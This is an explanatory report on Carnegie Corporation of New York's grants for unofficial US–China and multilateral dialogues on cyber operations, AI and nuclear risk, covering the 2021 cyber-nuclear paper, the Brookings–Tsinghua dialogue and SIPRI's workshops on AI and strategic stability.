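# Carnegie Corporation of New York's funding of Track II dialogues on AI, emerging technology and nuclear risk

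## How the Corporation funds unofficial dialogues

Carnegie Corporation of New York (the Corporation) is a private grantmaking foundation that Andrew Carnegie established in 1911. Most of its money goes to education, democracy and peace. A small part funds think tanks and universities that bring together experts from rival powers, chiefly the United States, China and Russia, to discuss topics such as nuclear weapons, cyber operations and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Diplomats call these unofficial meetings Track II dialogues.

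Carnegie Corporation of New York has done business as the Andrew Carnegie Foundation since June 9, 2026, though its legal name is the same. The foundation's *Media Center* page describes its priorities and grantmaking processes as unchanged. The page lists an endowment of $4.8 billion in September 2025 and a grant budget of $221 million for fiscal 2026. The International Program, which pays for dialogues, has more than $70 million a year to spend, according to The NonProfit Times' *Tepperman New VP At Carnegie Corporation*. The May 2026 article is about the program's new head, the former magazine editor Jonathan Tepperman.

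The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (the Endowment) is a separate organisation, a Washington think tank that Andrew Carnegie also founded. In *The Carnegie Trusts and Institutions* (2007), the Corporation counted 22 organisations that bear his name and called them "related by name only", but it also funds the Endowment. Its board approved $500,000 for the Endowment's Nuclear Policy Program in December 2025 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025). It added $1.6 million for the Endowment's China and Russia centres in March 2026 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026) and $1.5 million for its Middle East work in June (Andrew Carnegie Foundation, 2026). The Endowment also runs its own dialogues. Suzanne DiMaggio, one of its senior fellows, has led unofficial talks for over two decades, according to the Endowment. A "Carnegie dialogue" may therefore be one that the Endowment convened,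 one that the Corporation paid for, or both.

### Official, Track 1.5 and Track II meetings

In official diplomacy, or Track 1, participants represent their states. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in 1981 for meetings of scholars, scientists, retired generals and former ambassadors who do not represent their states. Track 1.5 meetings mix such people with serving officials who attend in a private capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, gives the example of US–China nuclear talks that brought together think-tank experts, retired officials, and active government and military officials.

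The term "Track II" is used loosely. The Corporation's *Track II Diplomacy Maintains Dialogue With North Korea* (2015) describes Track II as including current officials acting in "an unofficial" capacity, though others would call such dialogues Track 1.5. A grant's label therefore does not show whether current officials took part.

*Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, published by Founders Pledge, gives the fullest account of how meetings without official authority could affect what governments do. It draws on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, is not a neutral party, because it has itself paid for several US–China dialogues. One interviewee described the "trial balloon", in which officials ask a Track II participant to float a proposal to find out whether the other side would consider it.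 Diplomats can raise the proposal in the official talks if it draws interest, and no government loses face if it doesn't.

The more common route is briefing, in which participants go home and tell officials what they heard. Organisers told Founders Pledge that each side expects this of the other even when no official attends. Even without a formal proposal to report, participants can give officials information about a rival government, such as who came, who deferred to whom and which subject made people uncomfortable. A former US official in talks with China on AI and biology described the method as going to old colleagues to "basically debrief over a beer".

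The dialogues can also influence policy when a participant joins a government. Few specialists know both AI policy and China, so a government that needs one may hire someone who has spent years in these meetings. That person takes office already knowing foreign counterparts and how they see the problem.

Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. In 2015, the Corporation quoted former US defence secretary William Perry defining Track II as dialogue meant to "make up the perceived shortcomings in the official dialogue".

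Some government officials distrust Track II dialogues. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) attributed this partly to practitioners who exaggerated their successes or intruded on official business, which led officials to see them as "meddlesome amateurs". Dialogues also carry other risks, such as one side planting false information through the other's experts. *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a summary by the charity Founders Pledge, advises funders against dialogues that have no link to policymaking.

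### How a grant is made

Carnegie Corporation of New York does not accept unsolicited proposals. Instead, its programme staff usually look for organisations that can carry out the work they want done. The board of trustees votes on grants at quarterly meetings. Within about a week of each meeting, the Corporation publishes a list giving each grant's recipient, amount, duration and purpose in a phrase. Its *Grants Database* adds a short description.

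The board lists probably miss some grants. The board approved 242 grants at its four meetings from September 2025 to June 2026, none below $220,000, while the foundation's own ten-year total averages about 376 grants a year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that the foundation makes smaller grants that don't appear on the lists. A grant for a single dialogue session could be one of them.

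A project grant pays for one stated activity. In December 2025, for example, the board approved $350,000 for the National Academy of Sciences to hold "U.S.-Russia Track II dialogues on strategic stability". Core support goes to a whole programme or centre, which may spend it on salaries, research, travel or dialogues, so the stated purpose reveals less about how the money is used. The Endowment's $500,000 grant, approved at the same meeting, was core support. When the Corporation announced the grant to the press a month later, it described the purpose as "research and policy engagement" and left out the words "core support". Neither the original description nor the announcement gives the share for dialogues, so any figure for what the Corporation spends on them through the Endowment would be a guess.

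Recipients sometimes provide details that the Corporation's board list leaves out. The March 2026 list includes $600,000 over 36 months for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York non-profit, for "international dialogue on security challenges in Northeast Asia". According to NCAFP (2026), the grant is a renewal and supports a series called the Forum on Asia Pacific Security, which will include both Track II and Track 1.5 meetings. The committee's president said of their effect only that such discussions "can help inform policy".

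The Corporation makes an exception to its no-proposals rule for open calls. In January 2025 it invited proposals on how developments in AI, cyberspace, outer space and quantum technology affect nuclear risk. Its most recent call, the Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *International Program Call for Proposals* (2026), dates from October and is for peacebuilding work, including "diplomatic, dialogue, and mediation initiatives". Grants are $500,000 to $1.5 million over 12 to 36 months, and preference is given to work in which the United States is a central party. The minimum grant is more than the Corporation gave any of the dialogues it approved in September 2025.

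### The nuclear consortium

By its own count, the Corporation has made over 620 grants, worth about $180 million, to reduce nuclear dangers since 1983, and it calls itself the largest philanthropic funder in the field. That is partly because support from others has dwindled. In April 2025 it sought to attract new money through a group of funders, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. The Corporation's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) put the launch pledge at up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million over two years from the Corporation. The other members at launch were Founders Pledge; Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; PAX sapiens, which runs a nuclear-risk research programme called Open Nuclear Network; and an anonymous donor. The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation joined in January 2026.

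The Corporation leads and coordinates the consortium, but each funder controls its own decisions, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. The funders do not pool their money, and each issues its own grant agreements. The members know one another well. Carl Robichaud, who directs Longview Philanthropy's nuclear programme, led the Corporation's nuclear grantmaking for more than a decade, according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page.

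The first joint call opened in June 2025. The Corporation's *Call for Proposals* (2025) offered $50,000 to $750,000 over two years and suggested subjects including reliable communication during nuclear crises. Nearly 500 applications came in. In January 2026, the Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) named twelve winners, who shared $5.44 million.

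On the same day, the foundation announced a second, larger figure that is easy to confuse with the first. The Corporation's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) covers twenty grants, all of which the board had approved the month before. Only eight of them, worth just under $3 million, came through the consortium's call; the other twelve, worth about $5.2 million, were the Corporation's own. Four of the consortium's twelve projects list no money from the Corporation, including an Endowment project on relations between China and the West, whose backers include Longview and PAX sapiens.

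Two of the twenty grant descriptions explicitly mention dialogues. One is for the National Academy of Sciences' talks with Russian experts, and the other is for a series by the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington institute, on keeping nuclear weapons out of space. A third grant, to the London charity Inter Mediate, is for crisis channels between nuclear rivals. The three grants total $1.1 million, or 13 percent of the round. None of their descriptions mentions AI, which appears elsewhere in the round in a training programme for nuclear-policy specialists and a simulation platform.

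The Corporation's *Second Call for Proposals* followed in April 2026, with a deadline of May 29 and decisions due in late fall or winter. It raised the funding ceiling to $1 million over three years. Applicants choose from a list of activities that includes "Track 1.5 / Track II dialogues". The Corporation states that it does not typically prioritise meetings if the organisers cannot specify how the meetings will bring measurable changes in policy, practice or coordination.

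### One board meeting in numbers

The trustees approved 94 grants at their meeting on September 11, 2025, and the list from Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) has enough detail to sort the grants.

| | Grants | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants | 94 | $63.2 million | 100% |
| International Program | 34 | $25.5 million | 40% |
| Research on emerging technology and nuclear risk | 7 | $3.2 million | 5.1% |
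| International dialogues | 4 | $1.5 million | 2.4% |
| Dialogues with technology as their stated subject | 2 | $0.7 million | 1.1% |

The Corporation awarded the seven research grants through the January 2025 call. They include $500,000 for the Arms Control Association, a Washington non-profit, to develop safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. The four dialogue grants went to the Atlantic Council ($300,000, for US–China talks on high technology), the SecDev Foundation in Ottawa ($400,000, for a roundtable on military cyber stability), the German Marshall Fund ($400,000, for US–China talks on Taiwan) and the University of California, San Diego ($400,000, for a regional dialogue in Northeast Asia). Of these four, only the Atlantic Council and SecDev grants have technology in their descriptions.

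The Corporation put more than four times as much into studying emerging technology and nuclear risk as into dialogues on technology, and both amounts are small compared with its spending on African universities or American civic education. The dialogue figure is a minimum, because it excludes a $750,000 grant to the University of Pennsylvania for "dialogue, research, and outreach on China", whose description does not divide the money among those purposes. Including the whole grant would bring dialogues to 3.6 percent. The research grantees will also hold some dialogues, according to the Corporation's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2025). At the same meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative received $1 million in core support, which it may spend on meetings or anything else in its nuclear programme.

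Dialogues are also cheap. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost at $100,000 to $300,000 a session, mostly for venues and for briefings before and after, so a $400,000 grant buys between one and four meetings. Because a small share of the budget can fund several dialogues, the 2.4 percent is not a measure of how much the foundation values them. Still, dialogues seem to be a minor part of its work, and dialogues on technology only a small part of that.

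### What would count as influence

When the consortium launched, James McKeon, a program officer at the Corporation, told Axios, in *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, that one could call every day without nuclear use a success, but that the funders wanted to be more specific. For a dialogue, being specific means asking how far the evidence goes along four steps:

1. A meeting took place, with a known date, convenor and subject.
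2. The participants or the convenor published something, such as a joint statement, a report or a set of recommendations.
3. Someone briefed officials on what the group discussed.
4. An official credits the dialogue for a decision.

Some groups skip a step and brief ministries without publishing anything. A convenor can vouch for a meeting, a report or a briefing. For the last step, influence on a decision, credit from an official who made or witnessed the decision is stronger evidence than the convenor's own claim, because the convenor also needs the next grant. Founders Pledge, which is well disposed to these dialogues, concedes that self-promotion makes some claims of success hard to evaluate.

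Public evidence that a dialogue influenced policy is also rare, largely because the meetings are confidential. People speak openly in them because nobody will quote them. Organisers told Founders Pledge that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and talk more candidly outside them. A convenor who published what was said, and which official later heard it, would lose that candour. A government can use a meeting to test an idea only if it can deny being behind it. Officials have little reason to announce that an idea came from a conversation with a rival's experts, and they may not know, since the same idea can reach them through intelligence reports, embassies and think tanks at once. The lack of public credit is therefore weak evidence that a dialogue failed. The consortium still asks applicants for measurable change, although the most valuable results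 may be impossible to document.

Founders Pledge cites an analysis by the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt, which found that official mediation of conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial tracks accompanied it. Founders Pledge calls this evidence weak because the conflicts that attract several kinds of mediator may differ from other conflicts.

One Cold War case comes close to the fourth step. American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how to tell secret nuclear tests from earthquakes, because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its soil. Scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial East–West meetings, proposed sealed seismic detectors instead. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, both credited Pugwash with the breakthrough. The governments did not end up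 using the detectors, but the proposal restarted the deadlocked talks, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed.

Henry Kissinger's case is less clear. He attended Pugwash meetings in the 1960s and learned through that network, in Prague in 1967, that Moscow feared an American rapprochement with China. Two years later he became national security adviser, and he helped bring that rapprochement about. Although these events are documented, Founders Pledge declined to credit Pugwash, because Kissinger might have reached the same policy from his knowledge of European balance-of-power politics alone.

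## US–China talks on cyber attacks, nuclear command systems and AI

The best documented US–China dialogue that the Corporation has funded ran from 2017 to 2021. The Endowment and a Shanghai think tank brought experts together to work out what could happen if one country hacked the computer systems behind the other's nuclear weapons. These systems are part of nuclear command, control and communications, which means the people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use.

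### The cyber-nuclear project

The Corporation's board approved the 45-month grant in September 2017. The Corporation's online list of grants to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace does not give the amount. According to the grant description, the Endowment would bring together American, Chinese, British and Israeli officials and experts to compare views of the risk and look for technical and political ways to reduce it. The project focused on the United States and China because their governments had no regular talks, military or civilian.

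The main product was a working paper, *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, published in English and Chinese in April 2021. The Corporation funded the American side, and Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021) thank it for a grant that "enabled us to conduct this project and publish this paper". The Chinese partner, the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, received money from the China-United States Exchange Foundation in Hong Kong.

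Three of the seven authors belonged to the Endowment's team: Ariel Levite, George Perkovich and Lyu Jinghua, a visiting scholar. The Chinese team's authors were Lu Chuanying and Xu Manshu of the Shanghai institutes, Li Bin of Tsinghua University and Yang Fan of Xiamen University. Both teams also consulted people with first-hand knowledge of nuclear weapons and hacking. The Americans included Robert Schmidle, a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, and the Chinese included researchers from the military's National Defense University and from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear warheads. The paper lists no British or Israeli team.

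The group met in person six times between March 2017 and November 2019, including four times in Beijing, and held more than ten online seminars. The first two meetings took place before the board approved the grant. An earlier Corporation grant to the Endowment, for "a project on cybersecurity", was still running then and may have paid for them, though no source confirms this.

The authors describe the project as an "unofficial, expert-level study group". They started only once they were satisfied that both governments would welcome the research, and they consulted current and former government experts during the work.

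### How spying could look like an attack

Levite and colleagues are mainly worried about a nuclear crisis that neither government wants. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A nuclear-armed state has good reasons to spy on a rival's command system. It wants early warning of a strike, or reassurance that none is coming.
2. To spy from inside a system, hackers need much the same access and tools as they would need to sabotage it. The authors quote a veteran operator: "when you are in, you are in".
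3. The rival finds the intruder. Its officials need to know at once who broke in, on whose orders, and whether the aim was to listen or to disable something. Even long investigations rarely settle all of this.
4. Officials may then assume the worst, which is that the intruder is preparing an attack that would leave them unable to retaliate. They might raise the alert level of their forces, let local commanders launch without further orders, or fire while they still can.
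5. The state that was only spying sees these precautions and may take them for preparations to attack. It now has more reason to spy, or to strike.

Hackers may also end up in a nuclear system without knowing it. China may use a single command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles, and the Pentagon was planning to link the networks of all its services to one another and to nuclear command. An operation against conventional missiles, an early-warning satellite or a power supply could therefore look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent. Third parties also make it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false clues pointing to North Korea, but investigators eventually traced the attack to Russia.

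One danger specific to the two countries is that Chinese experts may underestimate how alarming Chinese spying on US nuclear command systems would look. They assume Washington knows that China's smaller arsenal could not disarm the United States. But American analysts see China as aggressive in cyberspace and would treat an intrusion into nuclear command as a grave threat.

The authors reason from public information and say they do not know what either country can actually do to the other's nuclear command system. AI is a side issue in the paper, but they warn that careless use of it in warning and command systems would make mistaken escalation more likely.

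### What the authors recommend

Some of the advice needs no agreement between the governments. Each could, in complete secrecy, put its cyber operations through political, technical, operational, intelligence and legal reviews before approving them. The authors expect that well-briefed leaders would be more careful, since they would have to explain any disaster afterwards. The two governments could then tell each other, in general terms, that only very senior officials can approve an operation that might touch nuclear systems.

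Other recommendations apply to only one government. The United States could acknowledge that it cannot escape Chinese nuclear retaliation. The American experts also want it to study, in classified settings, the possible consequences of its own operations against Chinese command systems. China could explain how it supervises its cyber forces. It could also protect its command systems by adding backup power and relying less on networks, and Washington could accept these changes as stabilising.

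The experts disagreed over several of the joint measures.

| Question | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Should each side pledge not to hack the core of the other's nuclear command system? | Mostly no. It would weaken deterrence, and they doubt that China would keep the promise. | Generally yes. It would ease the pressure to build more weapons and raise alert levels. |
| Should each side restrain hackers on its territory, and its allies? | Yes. It would help to build trust. | Doubtful that it was feasible in the political climate of the time. |
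| What has to come first? | China admits that it has offensive cyber capabilities and explains its doctrine. | The two sides establish trust. |
| Should the governments hold talks on the subject? | Yes, unanimously. | Largely yes, though the United States might gain more as the stronger party. |

The dispute over hacking is the hardest to resolve, because the Chinese experts want to rule out a capability that the Americans want to keep for limiting China's options in a war. The authors nevertheless outline several forms a pledge could take. In the least demanding form, neither side would reveal in advance which systems are off limits. If a government found an intruder in a core system, it would complain, and the other would be expected to withdraw or explain itself.

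There is no public sign that either government adopted these ideas. According to the paper, the two countries had no meaningful discussions on cybersecurity when it was published. A working group set up in 2013 had collapsed after the United States indicted five Chinese officers, and a dialogue between the two military staffs lasted from 2017 to 2018. On the four-step test of influence, the project produced meetings and a publication. It also consulted officials during the research, though this is weaker evidence of influence than briefing them on the results. No official has publicly credited the project with a decision.

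### The AI meeting of April 2025

Four years later the Endowment co-hosted a Track II meeting on AI itself, this time with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). According to the only detailed account, Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025), the experts met online on April 3, 2025. The chairs were Da Wei, director of CISS, and Rick Waters, director of Carnegie China, the Endowment's China centre.

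One session was about cooperation and competition between the two countries. Scott Singer of the Endowment described how Americans assess the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and Dong Ting of CISS argued against seeing AI only in geopolitical terms. The other was about the spread of AI to developing countries. Lu Chuanying, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, said these countries want the technology but often lack the capacity to manage its risks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Endowment described three views within the US government on AI exports.

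Tsinghua CISS reports a consensus that the two countries should coordinate more on AI safety standards and share their experience of regulation. Participants also discussed a global mechanism to monitor misuse of AI by non-state actors. The consensus does not commit anyone to action, and the CISS summary includes no joint text and does not mention nuclear weapons.

The summary does not name a funder either. The Corporation is connected to the meeting through a grant of core support to Carnegie China, which the board approved in March 2024 for 24 months and renewed in March 2026. The grant was active at the time of the meeting, and its description includes facilitating US–China dialogue, so it may have paid for some of Waters's time. But Singer, Winter-Levy and the Endowment's moderator all came from the Endowment's technology programme, and the Corporation's grant list shows no grant to that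 programme for the period. An online meeting also costs little beyond staff time. On the available evidence, the Corporation funded this meeting indirectly at most.

The description of the December 2025 grant to the Endowment's nuclear programme mentions continued work with Chinese experts on keeping advanced nuclear energy technology from helping the spread of weapons. It also lists wargames with policymakers and research on how AI affects escalation, but does not mention Chinese participation in either.

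### The Atlantic Council dialogue

In September 2025 the board of Carnegie Corporation of New York approved a $300,000 grant to the Atlantic Council, over 18 months, for "a U.S.-China dialogue on high-tech innovation and competition". Because this is a project grant for a named dialogue, the Corporation is clearly the dialogue's funder. There appears to be no public account of the meetings, the participants or the Chinese partner, and the grant's wording does not specify how much of the agenda concerns AI or security. At the usual cost of such meetings, the grant would pay for one to three. It runs until about March 2027, so a report may still appear.

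### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best-known US–China dialogue on AI and security has different funders. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run it with CISS since October 2019, and Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as the dialogue's funders. It had held 14 rounds by August 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The dialogue is a useful comparison because its organisers have explained in unusual detail how it works.

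They did so at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The group published nothing for its first few years, to take pressure off the conversation. Early on, each side wrote memos about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, said the memos took away an excuse that both countries would have to cut corners on safety if each believed the other did not understand the dangers.

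Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios for the group, including accidents with AI-enabled weapons and the use of AI near nuclear decisions. She designed them so that nobody could tell which country a scenario was about. At in-person sessions, the Americans and Chinese played on mixed teams. The group also compiled a glossary, published in August 2024, because the two sides kept using the same words differently. For the first six terms, it compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published and did not try to agree on a common one.

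The dialogue's strongest claim to influence concerns the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who led the American delegation, told the Brookings audience that the dialogue had agreed on this point before the presidents endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, went further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

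The order of events supports Kahl's more careful version. Brookings listed human control of nuclear use among the group's shared understandings in the spring of 2024, at least six months before Lima. But the United States had adopted the same principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so only China's agreement was new in Lima. Only Chinese officials could say whether the dialogue contributed to that agreement, and none has done so publicly. Kahl, a leader of the dialogue, and Forrest, a funder, both have an interest in crediting it.

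The Corporation cannot take credit as a funder for whatever the dialogue achieved. However, the Chinese participants in the Brookings dialogue and the April 2025 meeting with the Endowment overlap a good deal. Lu Chuanying, Dong Ting and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, took part in both. If one of them passes an idea to Beijing, it would be very hard to tell which dialogue or funder it came from.

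### What the governments did

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, after Biden and Xi had endorsed them the previous November. In Brookings' July 2026 podcast *From Geneva*, Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China centre, called the talks "shambolic" and said that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had met nine times by then and had hoped to prepare the ground, but its meetings evidently did not ensure that the governments agreed on what to discuss.

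The governments did not hold another AI dialogue for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start one. That same month Singer (2026), who had spoken at the April 2025 meeting, publicly called for talks to begin, arguing that conditions were much better than in 2024.

The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another exchange in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are nearly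 identical. The main difference is that the White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a new round of AI dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He said the two governments were building direct channels so that each could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. It is unclear from his reported remarks whether the exchange due that month had taken place.

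Experts from the unofficial talks had proposed something similar. The 2021 paper proposed a channel for messages of alarm and reassurance during a crisis. Xiao suggested emergency contact points for AI incidents on September 3, 2026, about three weeks before the governments announced theirs. These proposals are at most weak evidence that the dialogues influenced the governments, because hotlines between nuclear powers are an old idea, the 2021 proposal was about cyber threats, and neither government has credited any of the dialogues.

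### Objections to the talks

Hass told Brookings listeners that people inside and outside government doubt whether non-officials can achieve much. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, replied that serving officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and rely on outsiders to explore ideas. He conceded that a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than official talks, but said it might supply better ideas.

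A more specific complaint is that the participants lack technical knowledge. Those named in the April 2025 meeting all came from think tanks and universities, and none from a company that builds advanced AI. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and specialised safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the authority to act on it. Xiao replies that technical experts already discuss many of these problems in other international forums, and that the main obstacles are political. That is a fair defence of talks about hotlines and human control, but it is less convincing for talks about how to test a model before release, where technical details matter. Xiao recommends a regular joint technical working group for such questions.

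Others worry that the talks could give away secrets. Levite and colleagues report that, without trust, some Chinese experts regard requests for information about capabilities as "just another form of spying". China has also traditionally believed that ambiguity helps offset American advantages. To address the concern, Levite and colleagues used only public sources and described command systems in generic terms. Some participants argued that secrecy can backfire, because a stronger power that does not know what the weaker one has may overreact in a conflict.

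Remedies for these two problems can conflict. Engineers from AI companies would raise the technical level of a dialogue, but they also know things their employers and governments want to protect. Xiao adds that researchers need to be able to take part without fearing trouble over later travel or academic exchanges, and suggests meeting online or in third countries.

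## SIPRI's workshops on AI and nuclear weapons

The US–China dialogues left out the other nuclear powers. Experts from nearly all of those countries took part in a two-year project on AI and nuclear weapons that the Corporation funded at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The project ended in June 2020. Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges the Corporation's "generous financial support" without giving the amount.

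The project is a borderline case of Track II dialogue. Boulanin and colleagues call their workshops an example of it, and people from rival states used them to discuss nuclear dangers. But SIPRI held the workshops to gather material for its research. It did not set up two delegations to meet year after year, as Brookings and Tsinghua did, and the recommendations are SIPRI's own, since the authors take sole responsibility for the report. Some participants also came from government. Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, mentions the "military and official positions" of the Japanese experts, which would make the Beijing workshop closer to Track 1.5.

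### Four workshops and four books

SIPRI organised the workshops by region because it expected AI to affect nuclear risk differently in each. One in Stockholm covered Europe and North America, one in Beijing covered East Asia, and one in Colombo covered South Asia. A fourth, in New York, brought the regions together. Contributors to the project came from every nuclear-armed state except North Korea.

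SIPRI and a Chinese think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, co-hosted the Beijing workshop on September 6–7, 2018. Participants included Chinese, Japanese, South Koreans, Indians, Pakistanis, Russians and Americans. After the panel discussions, they split into smaller groups to invent crises involving military AI and work out how to defuse them.

SIPRI also published a volume of essays for each region. Vincent Boulanin edited the first, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), which presents the views of 14 Euro-Atlantic experts. Lora Saalman edited the East Asian volume, which has 13 contributors. Petr Topychkanov edited the South Asian volume, which came out between October 2019 and June 2020. The three editors, all SIPRI researchers, wrote the final report with their colleagues Su Fei and Moa Peldán Carlsson.

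The East Asian volume includes essays by the Russians Vasily Kashin and Vadim Kozyulin and by Li Xiang, Cai Cuihong, Liu Yangyue and Jiang Tianjiao from China. The final report, by contrast, identifies speakers at the workshops, including the Indians and Pakistanis, only by nationality.

### Where the experts disagreed

In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American missile attack was false. Participants at the workshops in Stockholm and New York worried that a machine-learning system could raise a similar false alarm and that its operators would trust it too much. A Russian expert was less worried, saying that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert check a warning against several systems before acting on it. Others replied that a poor or insecure state might skip such precautions, and participants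 repeatedly mentioned North Korea.

Chinese and Russian experts also fear the opposite error, a real attack that nobody detects in time, according to Saalman. Li's essay gives reasons for China to worry. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relies on mobile missiles that an enemy cannot be sure of finding. AI that analyses satellite images could reveal their routes and launch sites. Li cites a University of Missouri program that found Chinese surface-to-air missile sites in 42 minutes with about 90 percent accuracy, a task that would have taken a person nearly 60 hours. The program had trouble with camouflaged sites. If such methods still made an American first strike look feasible, China would have to put its weapons on higher alert, and both countries would then be more inclined to strike first.

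The two fears are hard to address together. A warning system tuned to miss no attack will produce more false alarms, and one that requires more confirmation leaves less time to respond to a real one.

Views also differed on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is developing. Its purported aim is to strengthen Russia's ability to retaliate, but Jiang warns that underwater drones make accidental launch and nuclear war more likely. Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun, both South Korean, object that Poseidon's reactor would explode along with its warhead, causing much greater and longer-lasting contamination.

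An American participant expected unmanned vehicles to lead to more skirmishing below the level of war but no greater risk of escalation, because losing a drone does a government less political damage than losing a crew. When China seized a US underwater drone in December 2016, it returned it about a week later and relations did not suffer much. A Pakistani participant considered a crisis in which India and Pakistan both had armed drones and had already escalated so far that they might put their nuclear weapons on alert. The participant thought Pakistan would then be more likely than India to escalate unintentionally, because India has stronger conventional forces and a policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

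### How AI could raise nuclear risk

Boulanin and colleagues define strategic stability narrowly, as when no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. (Cai argues for a wider definition that also covers conventional forces and states without nuclear weapons.) Strategic stability depends on each state's confidence that it could still retaliate after being attacked. AI could support that confidence by improving early warning or protecting command systems from hackers. But AI could also undermine it, mainly by helping an enemy find and destroy nuclear forces or shoot down the missiles that survive.

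Submarines are the most debated example. They are the hardest nuclear forces to find, but some analysts think swarms of cheap autonomous vehicles could change that. Naval experts are very sceptical, because water muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. The final report says that drones could watch the narrow passages submarines use to reach their patrol areas, but will not make the open ocean transparent. Such surveillance would matter most to China, France, India and Britain, which have only a few nuclear-armed submarines each.

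A new AI capability can do harm even if it does not work or exist. Because AI is software, rivals cannot count it by satellite or tell from the outside whether a drone steers itself. A government that overestimates its rival's progress may build more warheads, drop a no-first-use policy, raise the alert level of its forces or automate part of its launch procedure. It may also rush its own AI into service before the technology is reliable. Which state gains from AI therefore matters as much as how good the technology is. AI could restore a balance by helping a weaker power, but further gains by a dominant one could frighten other states.

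Participants also discussed how a crisis might turn nuclear. They found weaknesses in most of the scenarios.

| Type of escalation | What AI might contribute | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | An early-warning system reports an attack that is not happening, and officers have minutes to decide. | States with weapons on alert cross-check warnings. |
| Inadvertent | One side mistakes a surveillance drone for an armed one, or a third party spreads faked videos of an attack. | Neither would be enough without a serious crisis, and intelligence agencies should eventually expose a fake. |
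| Deliberate: first strike | A system predicts that an enemy is preparing to attack, and leaders strike first. | There are no data on nuclear attacks since 1945 to train it on, and leaders would want other evidence. |
| Deliberate: to avoid defeat | A state that is losing to an enemy with better AI turns to nuclear weapons. | Participants found this more credible, but AI would be only one cause of the imbalance. |

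One participant's scenario shows how a country without nuclear weapons could set off a crisis. An American ally loses control of an underwater surveillance drone and does not tell the United States. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect the drone but cannot identify it, and Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. The United States notices and does the same.

The authors doubt that AI alone could cause a nuclear war, and think political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Topychkanov warned against both overestimating the danger and doing nothing.

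### What SIPRI proposed

Some of the proposals are technical precautions that a state could adopt alone. It could keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the only link between them. It could also use several kinds of sensor, and algorithms trained on different data, so that a single flaw would not affect them all.

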